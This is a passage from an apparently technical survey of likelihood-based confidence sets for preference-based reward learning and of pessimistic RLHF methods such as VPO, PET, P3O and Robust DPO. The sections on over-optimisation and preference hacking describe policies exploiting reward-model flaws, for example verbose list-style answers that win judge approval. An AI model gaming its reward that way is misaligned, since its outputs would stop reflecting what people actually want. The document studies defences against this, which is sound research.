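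Markov's inequality limits the chance that R_n is large at one chosen n. Ville's inequality extends this to all n together: a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of the true reward never falls more than ln(1/δ) below Q_n, the sum of the logarithms of q_1, …, q_n. Keeping every reward function that meets this condition produces a confidence sequence, a series of sets that all contain the truth at once with the stated probability. Measured from the maximum-likelihood estimate r̂, the tolerance is

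ζ_n = ln(1/δ) + [L(r̂) − Q_n].

The bracketed term measures how much is lost by predicting labels in advance instead of fitting them afterwards. The learner can calculate every term in the formula.

Using the MLE as the numerator would remove the bracket, but the ratio would no longer be a martingale. If a person is indifferent between two options, each label has a true probability of one half. After one comparison, the MLE gives the observed label a probability of 1, whichever label it is. The ratio is therefore always 2, so its mean is 2 instead of 1. After ten comparisons of the same pair, the mean is 4.66, and it keeps growing with more comparisons.

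For a single pair, a simple predictor is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives A a probability of (wins for A + 1) / (comparisons + 2). If A wins seven of ten comparisons, the predictions multiply to 1/1,320, whatever the order of the labels. The logarithm is −7.19, compared with −6.11 for the best fit, so the bracket is 1.08 and the 95% tolerance is 3.00 + 1.08 = 4.07. With 70 wins in 100, the bracket is 2.17 and the tolerance is 5.17. The plausible probabilities of preferring A then run from 54% to 83%, instead of 61% to 78% at ζ = 1.92. The range is wider because the guarantee holds exactly and at every sample size. It still excludes indifference (50%), which Zhan and colleagues' formula narrowly included when we set the unknown constant to 1.

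### Weighting early observations

*Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) applied this construction to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option, sees a noisy outcome and tries to earn as much reward as possible. The predictor is the maximum-likelihood fit to the earlier data, with a small penalty on large weights. A poor predictor enlarges the set without affecting its coverage, and the first predictions are often poor. When an option differs from everything tried before, the early fit has no basis for predicting its outcome, and the resulting prediction loss stays in the bracket permanently.

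Emmenegger and colleagues therefore raise the i-th factor of the ratio to a power w_i between 0 and 1. Coverage survives because a power below 1 can only lower the factor's mean, as the square root did in the earlier error bound. For binary labels their weight is

w = 4 / (4 + b²),

where b² is an upper bound on the squared error that comes from lack of relevant data, not from noise. If the true weight vector has length 5, an option with features of length 1 in a completely new direction has a b² of 50 and a weight of about 0.07. As data accumulate in that direction, b² shrinks and the weight approaches 1.

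Down-weighting an observation also makes it less able to exclude wrong reward functions, though the learner can still use it in full when fitting the next predictor. The gain from down-weighting should be largest when outcomes have little noise, because a wrong prediction then lowers the likelihood sharply. The drop is milder with preference labels. A label that contradicts a predicted reward difference of 5 lowers the log-likelihood by about 5.

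In the experiments, learners chose among 64 points on a line or 100 points on a grid, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 or 0.10 in the payoffs. Other tests used heavier-tailed noise, survival times and counts, but no test used preference labels. Over ten runs of each test, the likelihood-ratio sets had the lowest median loss of all the methods with guaranteed coverage. They roughly matched a popular heuristic that sets the squared radius of an ellipsoid to 2 ln(1/δ). This is equivalent to a tolerance of ln(1/δ), or 3.0 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of parameters. The heuristic has no coverage guarantee, and its sets missed the truth much too often when coverage was checked after 15 rounds in 200 repeated runs. The likelihood-ratio sets contained the truth more often than required.

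The theory gives weaker guarantees on the set's size than on its coverage. For linear models, the bound on the set's size includes the ratio of the steepest to the flattest slope of the choice curve. This ratio has the same exponential growth as the curvature factor κ. The set is constructed without the ratio, so it may be much smaller than the bound. However, the set's tolerance becomes known only as the labels arrive.

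### A formula centred on the best fit

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, give a tolerance that a learner can calculate before seeing any binary label. Their set has the form used throughout this report, with the MLE at its centre. The reward is linear with d weights, and the weight vector lies in a convex region of vectors no longer than S. The tolerance is

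ζ = ln(1/δ) + d · ln( max(e, 2eSG/d) ).

G is the fastest rate at which the log-likelihood can change as the weights change. For n binary observations with features of length at most 1, Lee and colleagues bound G by (1 + S/2)n.

The proof begins with the likelihood ratio of each weight vector to the true one. Each ratio is a martingale, so their average over the whole region is one too, and Ville's inequality keeps that average below 1/δ at all times. The remaining task is to relate the average to the MLE. Shrink the region towards the MLE by a factor c. The small copy occupies a fraction c^d of the original volume, and each of its points is within 2Sc of the MLE, so its log-likelihood is at most 2SGc below the maximum. The average is therefore at least c^d × e^(−2SGc) times the ratio at the MLE. Taking logarithms gives

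L(r̂) − L(r*) ≤ ln(1/δ) + d ln(1/c) + 2SGc,

and the best choice, c = d/(2SG), produces the formula when it is below 1. Lee and colleagues reach the same inequality through a general bound for averages over probability distributions.

For d = 10, S = 5 and 1,000 observations at 95% confidence, the steepness bound is 3,500, so c = 1/3,500. The tolerance is about 94.6, the sum of 10 ln 3,500 ≈ 81.6 from the shrinking, 10 from the distance from the MLE, and 3.0 from the failure probability. Wilks's large-sample value for ten parameters is 9.15.

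Part of the difference is easy to remove. Changing the weights by one unit changes the log-likelihood of a binary label by at most 1, so G = 1,000 is also valid, and the tolerance falls to 82.1. For a comparison, the difference between the two options' feature vectors can have length 2, so G is 2,000 and the tolerance is 89.0.

The bound S now appears only inside a logarithm. Earlier sets for binary outcomes multiplied their radius by either a power of S or a factor like κ, which grows exponentially with S. The previous best radius, from a paper by the same group, was of order S ln(1/δ) + d ln(Sn/d), and that paper left removing the first S as an open problem. Under the new formula, doubling S from 5 to 10 raises the tolerance in the example from 94.6 to 106.9.

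The multiplying factor comes back if the learner uses an ellipsoid, which is easier to optimise over. To ensure the ellipsoid contains the likelihood region, Lee and colleagues set its squared radius to 2(1 + S)ζ plus a small regularisation term. The quadratic approximation described earlier would give 2ζ, so at S = 5 their squared radius is about six times as large.

They tested both versions on bandits with two weights, 20 random options in each of 10,000 rounds, and S from 4 to 10. Their formula gives final tolerances of about 28 at S = 4 and 32 at S = 10. Over ten runs, the likelihood region, the method of Emmenegger and colleagues and a tuned randomised method lost less reward than the other methods. The likelihood region seemed best at S = 8 and 10, with its constants taken straight from the theorem. The ellipsoid did worse than these three but better than the rest. One older method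 finished with a much tighter set than the ellipsoid but lost far more reward, so a tight final set does not ensure good choices in earlier rounds.

A rerun with ten options per round reversed part of this ranking, and Emmenegger and colleagues' method did better. Lee and colleagues attribute the change to the number of options, but they had also given the rival method a different penalty for fitting its predictor, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

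### Turning a posterior into a confidence set

The predictor can average the predictions of many reward functions, updating their weights after each label. Kirschner and colleagues build their framework on this averaging. If the weights are a Bayesian posterior, multiplying the successive predictions gives the average likelihood under the prior. Laplace's rule, for example, gives the predictions of a Bayesian who starts with every preference probability equally likely.

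Keeping every reward function whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density therefore gives a set with guaranteed coverage. The relative-belief approach from the Bayesian literature ranks parameter values by the same ratio, and Ville's inequality supplies a cut-off for it. With seven wins in ten and a uniform prior, a cut-off of 0.05 keeps win probabilities from 27% to 96%. This set has tolerance 4.07 and holds 99.8% of the posterior probability. A 95% credible set would be narrower, but it would not guarantee 95% coverage for every possible true reward.

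The prior must be fixed before the labels arrive, and it must not rule out the true reward. If it meets these conditions, a poorly chosen prior makes the set larger but not invalid. The same is true of a crude approximation to the posterior, provided the learner uses it to predict labels before seeing them. Variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors, gives a lower bound on the average likelihood, and Kirschner and colleagues show that the coverage guarantee still holds when this bound replaces the average likelihood.

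A learner can also avoid running the predictor if it knows that some predictor's total loss never exceeds the loss of the best fit by more than a known amount B. The tolerance ln(1/δ) + B is then valid. For a finite class, B is ln |R|, so the earlier tolerance of ln(|R|/δ) holds at every sample size at once. Using the actual gap between the two losses instead of B never makes the tolerance larger and can make it smaller. If 1,000 reward functions represent evenly spaced preference probabilities for one pair, and A wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the tolerance falls from 9.9 to 5.2.

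### How far apart the tolerances are

For the case with ten weights, S = 5 and 1,000 observations, the proposals differ by a factor of about 60.

| Rule at 95% | Tolerance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wilks | 9.15 | approximation for one large sample |
| Average over a uniform prior | about 27 | all sample sizes, calculated from the data |
| Lee and colleagues, G = 1,000 | 82 | all sample sizes, known in advance |
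| Zhan and colleagues, unstated constants set to 1 | 88 | none until someone supplies the constants |
| Lee and colleagues, G = 3,500 | 95 | all sample sizes, known in advance |
| Kirschner and colleagues, general bound for logistic models | 556 | all sample sizes, known in advance |

The last value comes from ln(1/δ) + 10d ln(e + Sn/2d), which uses a worst-case bound for online logistic prediction, including that bound's factor of 10.

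The figure of 27 comes from a standard approximation to the average likelihood, which treats the log-likelihood as quadratic around its maximum. The gap between the best fit and the average is half the log-determinant of the curvature matrix, minus (d/2) ln 2π, plus the logarithm of the volume of the region. If the data are spread evenly over ten directions and every slope is at its maximum of 0.25, these terms are 16.1, −9.2 and 17.0. No other arrangement of the data gives a larger determinant, so 27 is about the most the tolerance can be while the approximation holds.

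Lee and colleagues' proof starts from the same average, so the difference between 27 and 95 comes from the step that simplifies the formula. That step assumes that the log-likelihood falls from its peak at the steepest possible rate, although it is nearly flat there.

The rule used to set the tolerance can determine whether the data are enough to rank any options. Suppose the best fit gives the better option in every pair a 70% chance of winning, and the better options win 700 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward function that scores all options equally then has a log-likelihood 82.3 below the maximum. With a tolerance of 95, the set includes this function and so cannot rank any two options, but a tolerance of 27 excludes it by a wide margin. For a model this small, calculating the tolerance from the data seems worth the computation.

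### Ratings and comparisons together

A likelihood can combine different kinds of feedback. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, consider a learner that can ask a person either to rate one option or to compare two. A rating depends on the option's reward and a comparison on the difference between two rewards, and the same weights determine the rewards in both cases. Adding the two log-likelihoods gives one MLE and one plausible set, with the tolerance set by Lee and colleagues' formula. Ratings also provide information about the overall level of reward, which cannot be learned from comparisons alone.

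Zeng and colleagues convert the set into a single ellipsoid to find the best option. At each step, the learner asks the question that should best separate the leading option from the others, and it stops once every weight vector in the ellipsoid ranks the same option first. The guarantee still holds when the data determine the stopping point, because it covers all sample sizes.

Whether a rating or a comparison gives the learner more information depends on which falls on a steeper part of the choice curve. Suppose ratings are yes-or-no and three options have rewards of 5, 4 and 4. Nearly every rating is then a yes, and the slope of the curve is at most 0.018. For a comparison of the best option with another, the slope is 0.197, about 11 times as steep. If the rewards are instead 5, −5 and −5, the slope is 0.0066 for ratings but only 0.000045 for comparisons with the best option, because their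 outcome is almost certain.

In simulations with 2 to 12 weights and 30 runs each, the combined method needed fewer questions on average than ratings alone, comparisons alone or an earlier method for logistic models. In another set of simulated problems, where one option was a slightly rotated copy of the best, it did about as well as ratings alone, while comparisons alone needed more than 20 million questions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if people's ratings and comparisons reflect different preferences, because they build the confidence set on the assumption that one reward underlies both.

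### Large neural reward models

Lee and colleagues' formula cannot give a tolerance below d, because the logarithm is at least 1. For a large network, the set therefore cannot be used to rank any two options, as with Wilks's tolerance. The optimisation is also harder, because a network's log-likelihood does not have a single peak and its set is not convex. With linear rewards both properties hold, so standard methods reliably find the MLE and the least favourable member.

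The sequential construction avoids the first difficulty because it needs neither a parameter count nor the MLE. A developer could train a reward model on the labels in batches and record its predictions for each batch before training on that batch. Suppose that over 10,000 comparisons these predictions have an average loss of 0.60 per label. The 95% confidence set contains every reward function with a total loss of at most 6,003. It excludes the function that scores all options equally, whose total loss is 6,931. If the true reward has an average loss of 0.55, its total loss is 5,500 and it is well inside the set.

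The set would also contain networks that have memorised the labels and give arbitrary rewards to everything else. Their loss is close to zero, so the tolerance would be about 6,000 if measured from the best fit. For neural rewards, excluding such networks is therefore a bigger obstacle than coverage. A cautious planner that searched the set for the least favourable reward could find one that gave a low reward to any response unlike those in the data. To prevent this, the class has to limit how rewards can vary between similar responses, while still containing the true reward.

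Deep networks can help, as in X-ray tomography, where a scanner sends X-rays through an object from many angles and a computer reconstructs an image from the photon counts. In *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, Gätzner and Kirschner (2026) use a network to reconstruct the image from the angles measured so far and predict the counts at the next one. The accumulated prediction loss then sets the threshold for a set of plausible images. The set ranges over the image's 16,384 pixel values, not the network's weights, so the network's size doesn't enter the tolerance.

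Better predictors made the sets much tighter. Gätzner and Kirschner simulated scans of 100 images from each of three collections, ten times each, and measured how far the threshold lay above the true image's loss. For scans of computer chips at the highest X-ray intensity, the average gap was about 1.6 million with a classical reconstruction method, 230,000 with maximum likelihood and 44,000 with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The sets missed the true image in no more than 5% of runs, as the theory requires.

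The same approach could work for preferences. A large network would predict the labels, and the confidence set would include only rewards from a simpler class, such as linear functions of a pretrained model's features. The threshold could then be far lower than the one a worst-case formula gives, though the true reward would have to belong to the simpler class.

The problem is easier in tomography than with preferences for two reasons. The probability of each photon count follows from physics, whereas the Bradley-Terry model is only an assumption about people. A full scan also passes through every part of the object, whereas a preference dataset leaves most possible responses untested. Even in tomography, Gätzner and Kirschner found that worst-case limits for individual pixels were very wide, because their set does not require images to look realistic. They obtained narrower ranges by using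 the diffusion model to generate realistic images on the edge of the set. A planner could similarly restrict its search to reward functions that a trained model classifies as realistic, but the coverage guarantee would no longer protect its choice if the true reward were not among them.

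## From a tolerance to a penalty in language-model training, 2024 to 2026

A tolerance determines which reward functions belong to the plausible set, but a cautious planner must also find the least favourable one. This is the harder task for a language model, because the search runs over all the weights of a reward network, the answer changes whenever the policy changes, and checking whether a candidate belongs to the set requires a pass through every recorded comparison. In the appendix to their FREEHAND paper, Zhan and colleagues suggest working around this by replacing the limit on poor fit with a penalty for it. Most later methods for language models start from the same replacement.

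### The Lagrangian form

Write S(r) = L(r̂) − L(r) for the shortfall of a reward function r, which the plausible set limits to ζ. The Lagrangian form drops this limit and looks for the policy π that maximises

min over r in the class of [ J(π; r) − J(μ; r) + η S(r) ].

The multiplier η is zero or more. The minimisation can now use any reward function in the class, but each unit of shortfall adds a penalty of η units of reward. A larger multiplier keeps the minimisation closer to the best fit, as a smaller tolerance does.

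Training alternates between two small steps. The first samples responses from the policy and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The second samples one response from the policy, one from the reference policy and one recorded comparison. It then adjusts the reward model to lower the score of the policy's response relative to the reference response and to make the recorded label more probable. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments with this procedure, but they cite earlier work in which the same change made another pessimistic algorithm practical.

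### Reading a tolerance off a multiplier

Suppose training ends at a saddle point, a policy π̂ and a reward function r̃ that neither step can improve. Then π̂ solves FREEHAND's original problem with a tolerance of S(r̃). No reward function with a shortfall of S(r̃) or less gives π̂ a lower lead than r̃ does, because the minimisation step could otherwise improve on r̃. Under r̃, no other policy has a higher lead than π̂, so no other policy has a better worst case. A developer could therefore find the tolerance after training by calculating the shortfall of the final reward function.

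When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the log-likelihood is concave and the lead is linear in the weights. Under mild conditions, a saddle point then exists and every tolerance has a matching multiplier. The table uses the earlier example, in which A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, C beat B in 3 of 4, and the reference policy always gives B.

| Multiplier η | Plan | Implied tolerance |
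|---|---|---|
| 5 | always C | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 87% A, 13% C | 0.11 |
| 0.105 | 94% A, 6% C | 1.92 |
| 0.048 | 95% A, 5% C | 8.75 |
| 0.01 | 20% A, 1% C, 79% B | 8.75 |

The implied tolerance stops at 8.75 because r̃ then scores all three responses equally. Lowering the multiplier further only moves the policy towards B.

A multiplier sets a penalty per unit of shortfall, so the shortfall it permits depends on the policy under test. At η = 0.5, the least favourable reward function for a policy that always gives A has a shortfall of 0.09. For a policy that always gives C, the shortfall is 2.20, because four comparisons constrain C's reward only weakly. If η is below 1/3, C's worst-case reward has no lower limit. C won three comparisons, so lowering its reward by one unit raises the penalty by at most 3η, which is then less than the one-unit drop in reward.

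The right multiplier also depends on the amount of data. In the quadratic approximation, the implied tolerance is proportional to 1/(η²n) for n comparisons. If η is fixed, the tolerance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so keeping it constant requires η to fall in proportion to 1/√n. If the weight on the average log-likelihood is fixed instead, the implied tolerance on the total log-likelihood grows in proportion to n.

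### Neural networks

The log-likelihood of a network is not concave in its weights, so some tolerances have no corresponding multiplier. Suppose a class has only three reward functions. The best fit gives a policy a lead of 1, the second gives it 0.5 with a log-likelihood shortfall of 2, and the third gives it −1 with a shortfall of 3. At a tolerance of 2, the worst-case lead is 0.5. But no multiplier η selects the second function, because the minimisation selects the best fit when η is above 2/3 and the third function when it is below. A small change in the multiplier can therefore greatly increase caution, here by lowering the lead from 1 to −1.

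Training may also fail to reach a saddle point, because each update to the policy changes the reward model's optimization problem, and vice versa. Penalizing poor fit to the preference data also does not stop a flexible reward network from giving very low rewards to responses that the data does not cover.

The coverage guarantee no longer holds after these changes. It requires a tolerance at least as large as a known value, but developers choose the multiplier without using the formulas in the last section. They try several values and keep the one whose policy performs best.

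### Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) avoid the alternating steps by adding a KL penalty. For a prompt x and a response y, the value of a policy becomes

V(π; r) = average of r(x, y) under π − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The offline version of their method, VPO, finds the reward function that minimises

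−L(r) + α × [ max over π of V(π; r) ].

This is the Lagrangian form with α = 1/η and the order of the minimum and maximum reversed, which makes no difference when a saddle point exists. For any given r, a standard result gives the best policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

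Mei and colleagues use this equation twice. First, the term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from every reward difference. The log-likelihood can then be written with the policy alone:

L = Σ log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ),

where w is the preferred response and l the other. Maximising this expression by itself is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

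Second, the value of the best policy is the average of r − β log(π_r/π_ref). By the rearranged equation, this equals β log Z(x) for every response, so its average is the same whichever policy produces the responses. Mei and colleagues take the average under a fixed calibration policy π_cal. They can also require rewards to average zero under π_cal, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the comparison probabilities. The value of the best policy is then −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) under π_cal.

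Putting the two results together, VPO trains the policy to minimise

−L − αβ × [ average of log π(y|x) under π_cal ],

apart from a constant. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss, which makes the responses of the calibration policy more probable. No reward model or inner search remains. If π_cal produces the preferred responses in the dataset, the term is the familiar loss for imitating good answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues found this at about the same time, in a paper with the subtitle "Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

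To see what the extra term does in the three-response example, suppose π_ref gives each response with probability 1/3, β is 1, and π_cal always gives B.

| α | A | B | C | Implied tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 37% | 16% | 47% | 0 |
| 2 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | 54% | 30% | 16% | 2.04 |

The term sharply lowers C's reward but hardly changes A's, which a hundred comparisons support. The last row uses α = √n, from Mei and colleagues' theorem. Because η = 1/α, this choice keeps the implied tolerance roughly constant as the data grow.

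Suppose a fourth response, D, appears in no comparison. Moving probability to D does not change the DPO loss if the ratios among A, B and C stay the same. With any positive α, the VPO loss is lowest when D has zero probability, even if D is the best response, unless π_cal sometimes gives D. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) combines policies trained on separate parts of the data to avoid such a dependence on the data distribution.

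DPO already contains a KL penalty, which many developers count on to prevent over-optimisation. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that the penalty can fail to do so. Even when the data cover the good responses well, a single comparison involving a poor response can lead DPO and several related methods to a bad policy. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy and doesn't account for how well the data support the move.

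VPO's guarantee is weaker than FREEHAND's. It covers linear rewards with bounded weights and gives an error of order 1/√n, multiplied by constants. Unlike in FREEHAND's bound, these constants include a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the policy VPO returns. If some direction in feature space is untested, this factor can grow with n and make VPO's bound useless.

### What the VPO experiments test

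Only one experiment has tested the pessimistic version of VPO on language models. Mei and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each correct answer with each of three wrong ones. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Flan-T5-XL with VPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and tuned every method on validation data. VPO had the highest accuracy on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training iterations, while VPO's held steady.

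This is good evidence that the supervised term prevents the decline, but the setting is favourable. Every label comes from the answer key, so the labels contain no noise, and imitating the preferred answers is the same as learning the right ones. Simulations with randomly drawn rewards, averaged over 50 runs, test the statistical claim more directly. VPO lost less than a policy based on the best-fitting reward, both with 10 options and with 50 options and linear rewards.

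Mei and colleagues' more prominent benchmark results concern optimism rather than pessimism. When a learner can collect new comparisons, they reverse the sign of the extra term, so that training favours rewards with a high best value. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 22.5%, against 22.2% for repeated DPO. A difference this small is at most weak evidence about whether optimism helps, and it is no evidence about pessimism.

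### A pessimistic reward model

VPO cannot drop the KL penalty, because the formula for the best policy depends on it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the penalty is often too cautious, since it also rules out good policies that are far from the reference. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, by minimising

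(value of π_r − value of π_ref, both under r) + β_fit × (prediction loss of r).

Here π_r is the best-of-n policy that samples n responses from a base model and returns the one with the highest reward under r. Among best-of-n policies, the one that selects with r has the highest value under r, so the inner maximisation needs no training. Each step samples responses, lowers the reward of the selected response relative to a reference response, and adjusts the reward model to fit a batch of comparisons. A developer can then train any policy against the finished reward model.

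The implied set is again a likelihood region whose tolerance depends on the policy. In the theorem, the weight β_fit grows like √n and like (1 + e^R)², where n is the number of comparisons and rewards lie between −R and R. This growth fits a loss averaged over comparisons, although Xu and colleagues write the loss as a sum. If n is 10,000 and the logarithm that measures the size of the reward class is 10, the formula gives about 89 for R = 1 and about 2,900 for R = 3. Xu and colleagues set β_fit to 10 in the experiments and cite the set-up of the original DPO paper as justification, but DPO has no weight of this kind, so the number has no statistical basis here.

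The experiments used Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, for every policy and reward model. The training data was TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged the resulting summaries against ones written by people. With best-of-n selection at n = 16, summaries chosen by the pessimistic reward model won 38.2% of these comparisons, while those chosen by the ordinary reward model won 28.4%. The figures were 39.2% and 32.0% at n = 64, and 36.8% and 34.2% at n = 128.

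The more revealing test uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | Divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model leads to a collapse and the pessimistic one does not, so PET clearly protects against over-optimisation. But PET's best result is only 0.6 points above the best result with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism can replace that penalty without improving much on it.

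The supervised loss of Liu, Lu and colleagues scored 34.0% in the same comparison, below plain DPO's 38.8%. The second task was to continue film reviews so that they sound positive. The same model supplied the preference labels and the final scores, so the true reward was known. The supervised loss scored 93.5 on this task and DPO scored 95.0. PET with PPO scored 98.3, clearly ahead of all the baselines, with about a quarter of the data used in the original DPO experiment. In direct comparisons of summaries, PET with PPO beat the six alternatives between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

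Without the KL penalty, the least favourable reward function may not be enough to identify the cautious plan, a theoretical drawback that these averages do not reflect. In the three-response example at η = 0.105, that reward function puts both A and C 0.45 above B. It therefore gives no reason to prefer A to C, although the cautious plan is 94% A and C's own worst-case lead is −0.96. A KL penalty removes the problem because each reward function then has a single best policy.

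### Pessimism about preferences

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a likelihood region, but one made up of preference functions rather than reward functions. A preference function gives the probability that one response beats another for every pair, and it can contain cycles that no reward function could produce. The paper defines the region with the average loss, so the tolerance is per comparison.

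With preferences instead of rewards, a policy's score is the probability that its responses beat those of an opponent policy chosen to make that probability low. This changes what a cautious policy does. Suppose the data show that response 1 always beats response 2 and never include response 3. With rewards, a cautious planner would avoid response 3. With preferences, the opponent can play response 3, and some plausible preference function makes it beat everything else, so the cautious policy plays response 3 half the time as protection. Gupta and colleagues therefore limit the opponent to policies that the data cover. They prove that the resulting policy is preferred to any covered policy with probability at least one half minus an error term.

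The practical algorithm, P3O, replaces the likelihood region with a penalty of weight λ. To avoid reloading the comparisons during training, P3O also approximates the shortfall in log-likelihood per comparison by the KL divergence between the best fit's predictions and the current ones, averaged over pairs of typical responses. The two are equal if the best fit matches the observed frequencies and the pairs resemble the data. PRPO is the same algorithm with a Bradley-Terry reward model in place of the general preference function.

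The same λ permits a more pessimistic prediction when the relevant comparisons are rarer. Suppose the best fit gives a policy's responses a 70% chance of winning, and λ is 32. If all the pairs in the penalty are of this kind, the least favourable prediction is 69.3%. It falls to 62.7% if a tenth of the pairs are, and to 20% if only one in a hundred are.

Gupta and colleagues tested P3O and PRPO on TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For TL;DR, the policy had 770 million parameters and the preference and reward models had 3 billion; for the dialogues, the models had 8 billion. The baselines were DPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the responses. On summaries, P3O and PRPO beat all three baselines and did not deteriorate over 20,000 training steps, although their KL coefficient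 was only 0.00001. The baselines needed coefficients of 0.01 to 1 to avoid over-optimisation.

On the dialogues, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote responses 40–50% longer than P3O and PRPO did, and REINFORCE wrote nearly all of its responses as lists. Nash-EMA still beat both pessimistic methods when the judge had its standard instructions. When the instructions also asked for responses that were not too wordy, P3O and PRPO did far better against it. The instructions for summaries described a rater "who prefers very short and high quality summaries", which favours methods that avoid long output. The result on summaries therefore shows resistance to one well-known kind of reward hacking more than a general gain in quality.

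For summaries, Gupta and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 1 to 64 and kept 32. For dialogues, they tried 32 and 64 and kept 64, so a larger value might have done better. They selected settings by performance under the Gemini judge. They tuned the baselines the same way, which makes the comparison fair to them, but this tuning uses thousands of judgements that a learner with only the original comparisons would not have. In a small three-option test, they built a set explicitly, with intervals around the best fit, and chose the smallest one that contained the true preferences, which requires knowing those preferences in advance.

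### Ellipsoids and reweighting

Methods based on an ellipsoid need no inner search. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) give each response its own reward and count how often people compared each pair. The counts define an ellipsoid around the best-fitting rewards r̂, much like the one Zhu and colleagues built for linear rewards. The radius again contains an unspecified constant and the smallest slope of the logistic curve. They then enclose the ellipsoid in a box, which gives each response y a separate margin u(y). The least favourable reward is r̂(y) − u(y), and the robust policy is the DPO policy multiplied by e^(−u(y)/β) and rescaled, so a developer can correct a finished DPO model without retraining it.

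The box loses the benefit of judging a policy as a whole. Ahmed and colleagues add a further problem by measuring rewards from the average over all responses, which spreads uncertainty about one response to the others. In the three-response example with a radius of 2, the margins are 0.36 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.67 for C. The correction therefore lowers C relative to B by only 0.33, although the ellipsoid allows the difference between them to be 1.0 smaller than estimated. With B as the reference, the margins would be 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 1.0 for C, so the correction would lower C relative to B by the full 1.0.

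In a gridworld, a simple simulated grid of squares, Robust DPO earned an average return of 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. The language-model test, with Qwen2.5-0.5B on Anthropic's dialogues, provides very little evidence. Reweighting left the accuracy at predicting preferences at 0.58 (95% interval 0.48 to about 0.67), so even the base model may be no better than chance. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05. The weights came from a score based on DPO's margins, so the test did not use the ellipsoid.

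Counting comparisons of individual responses doesn't work for larger models because few responses occur twice. AdvPO, a method from 2024, instead put an ellipsoid around the last-layer weights of a trained reward model and treated the earlier layers as fixed features. An information-theoretic reward model from 2025 also uses an ellipsoidal distance, in a compressed representation of the responses. These methods take much less compute than training a second network as an adversary, but they don't account for errors in the features. A likelihood region over the whole network would account for them, but in practice it includes far too many reward functions. The radius of the ellipsoid replaces the tolerance, and someone still has to choose it.

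### Setting the strength from the KL penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a paper from June 2026, try to remove that choice. They assume that the developer has a probability distribution p for the reward of each response, for example from a Bayesian treatment of the last layer. An imagined adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest total of average reward and cost is

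r̃ = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) under p ).

Suppose a response has a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.6. Then r̃ is 1.52 at β = 10, 0.15 at β = 1 and −1.77 at β = 0.1. It approaches the average as β grows and the worst possible value, −2, as β approaches zero. Developers who train several reward models use both the average and the worst value.

They also use a third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance. If p is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the formula becomes exactly m − s²/(2β). For other distributions this is an approximation, and it can be too cautious. In the example it gives −5.6 at β = 0.1, well below the lowest reward possible under p.

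In the Gaussian case, the formula is the Lagrangian form for a single response. The shortfall of a reward r is approximately (r − m)²/(2s²). The sum of r and β times this shortfall is smallest at r = m − s²/β, where it equals m − s²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues therefore in effect set the multiplier η equal to the KL coefficient β, which implies a tolerance of s²/(2β²).

Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity. They say that the coefficients play distinct roles and that one could use cβ for the adversary, with c expressing the desired pessimism. Choosing c amounts to choosing a multiplier. Pessimism is also a choice, because their Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. They report no language-model experiments that would favour c = 1.

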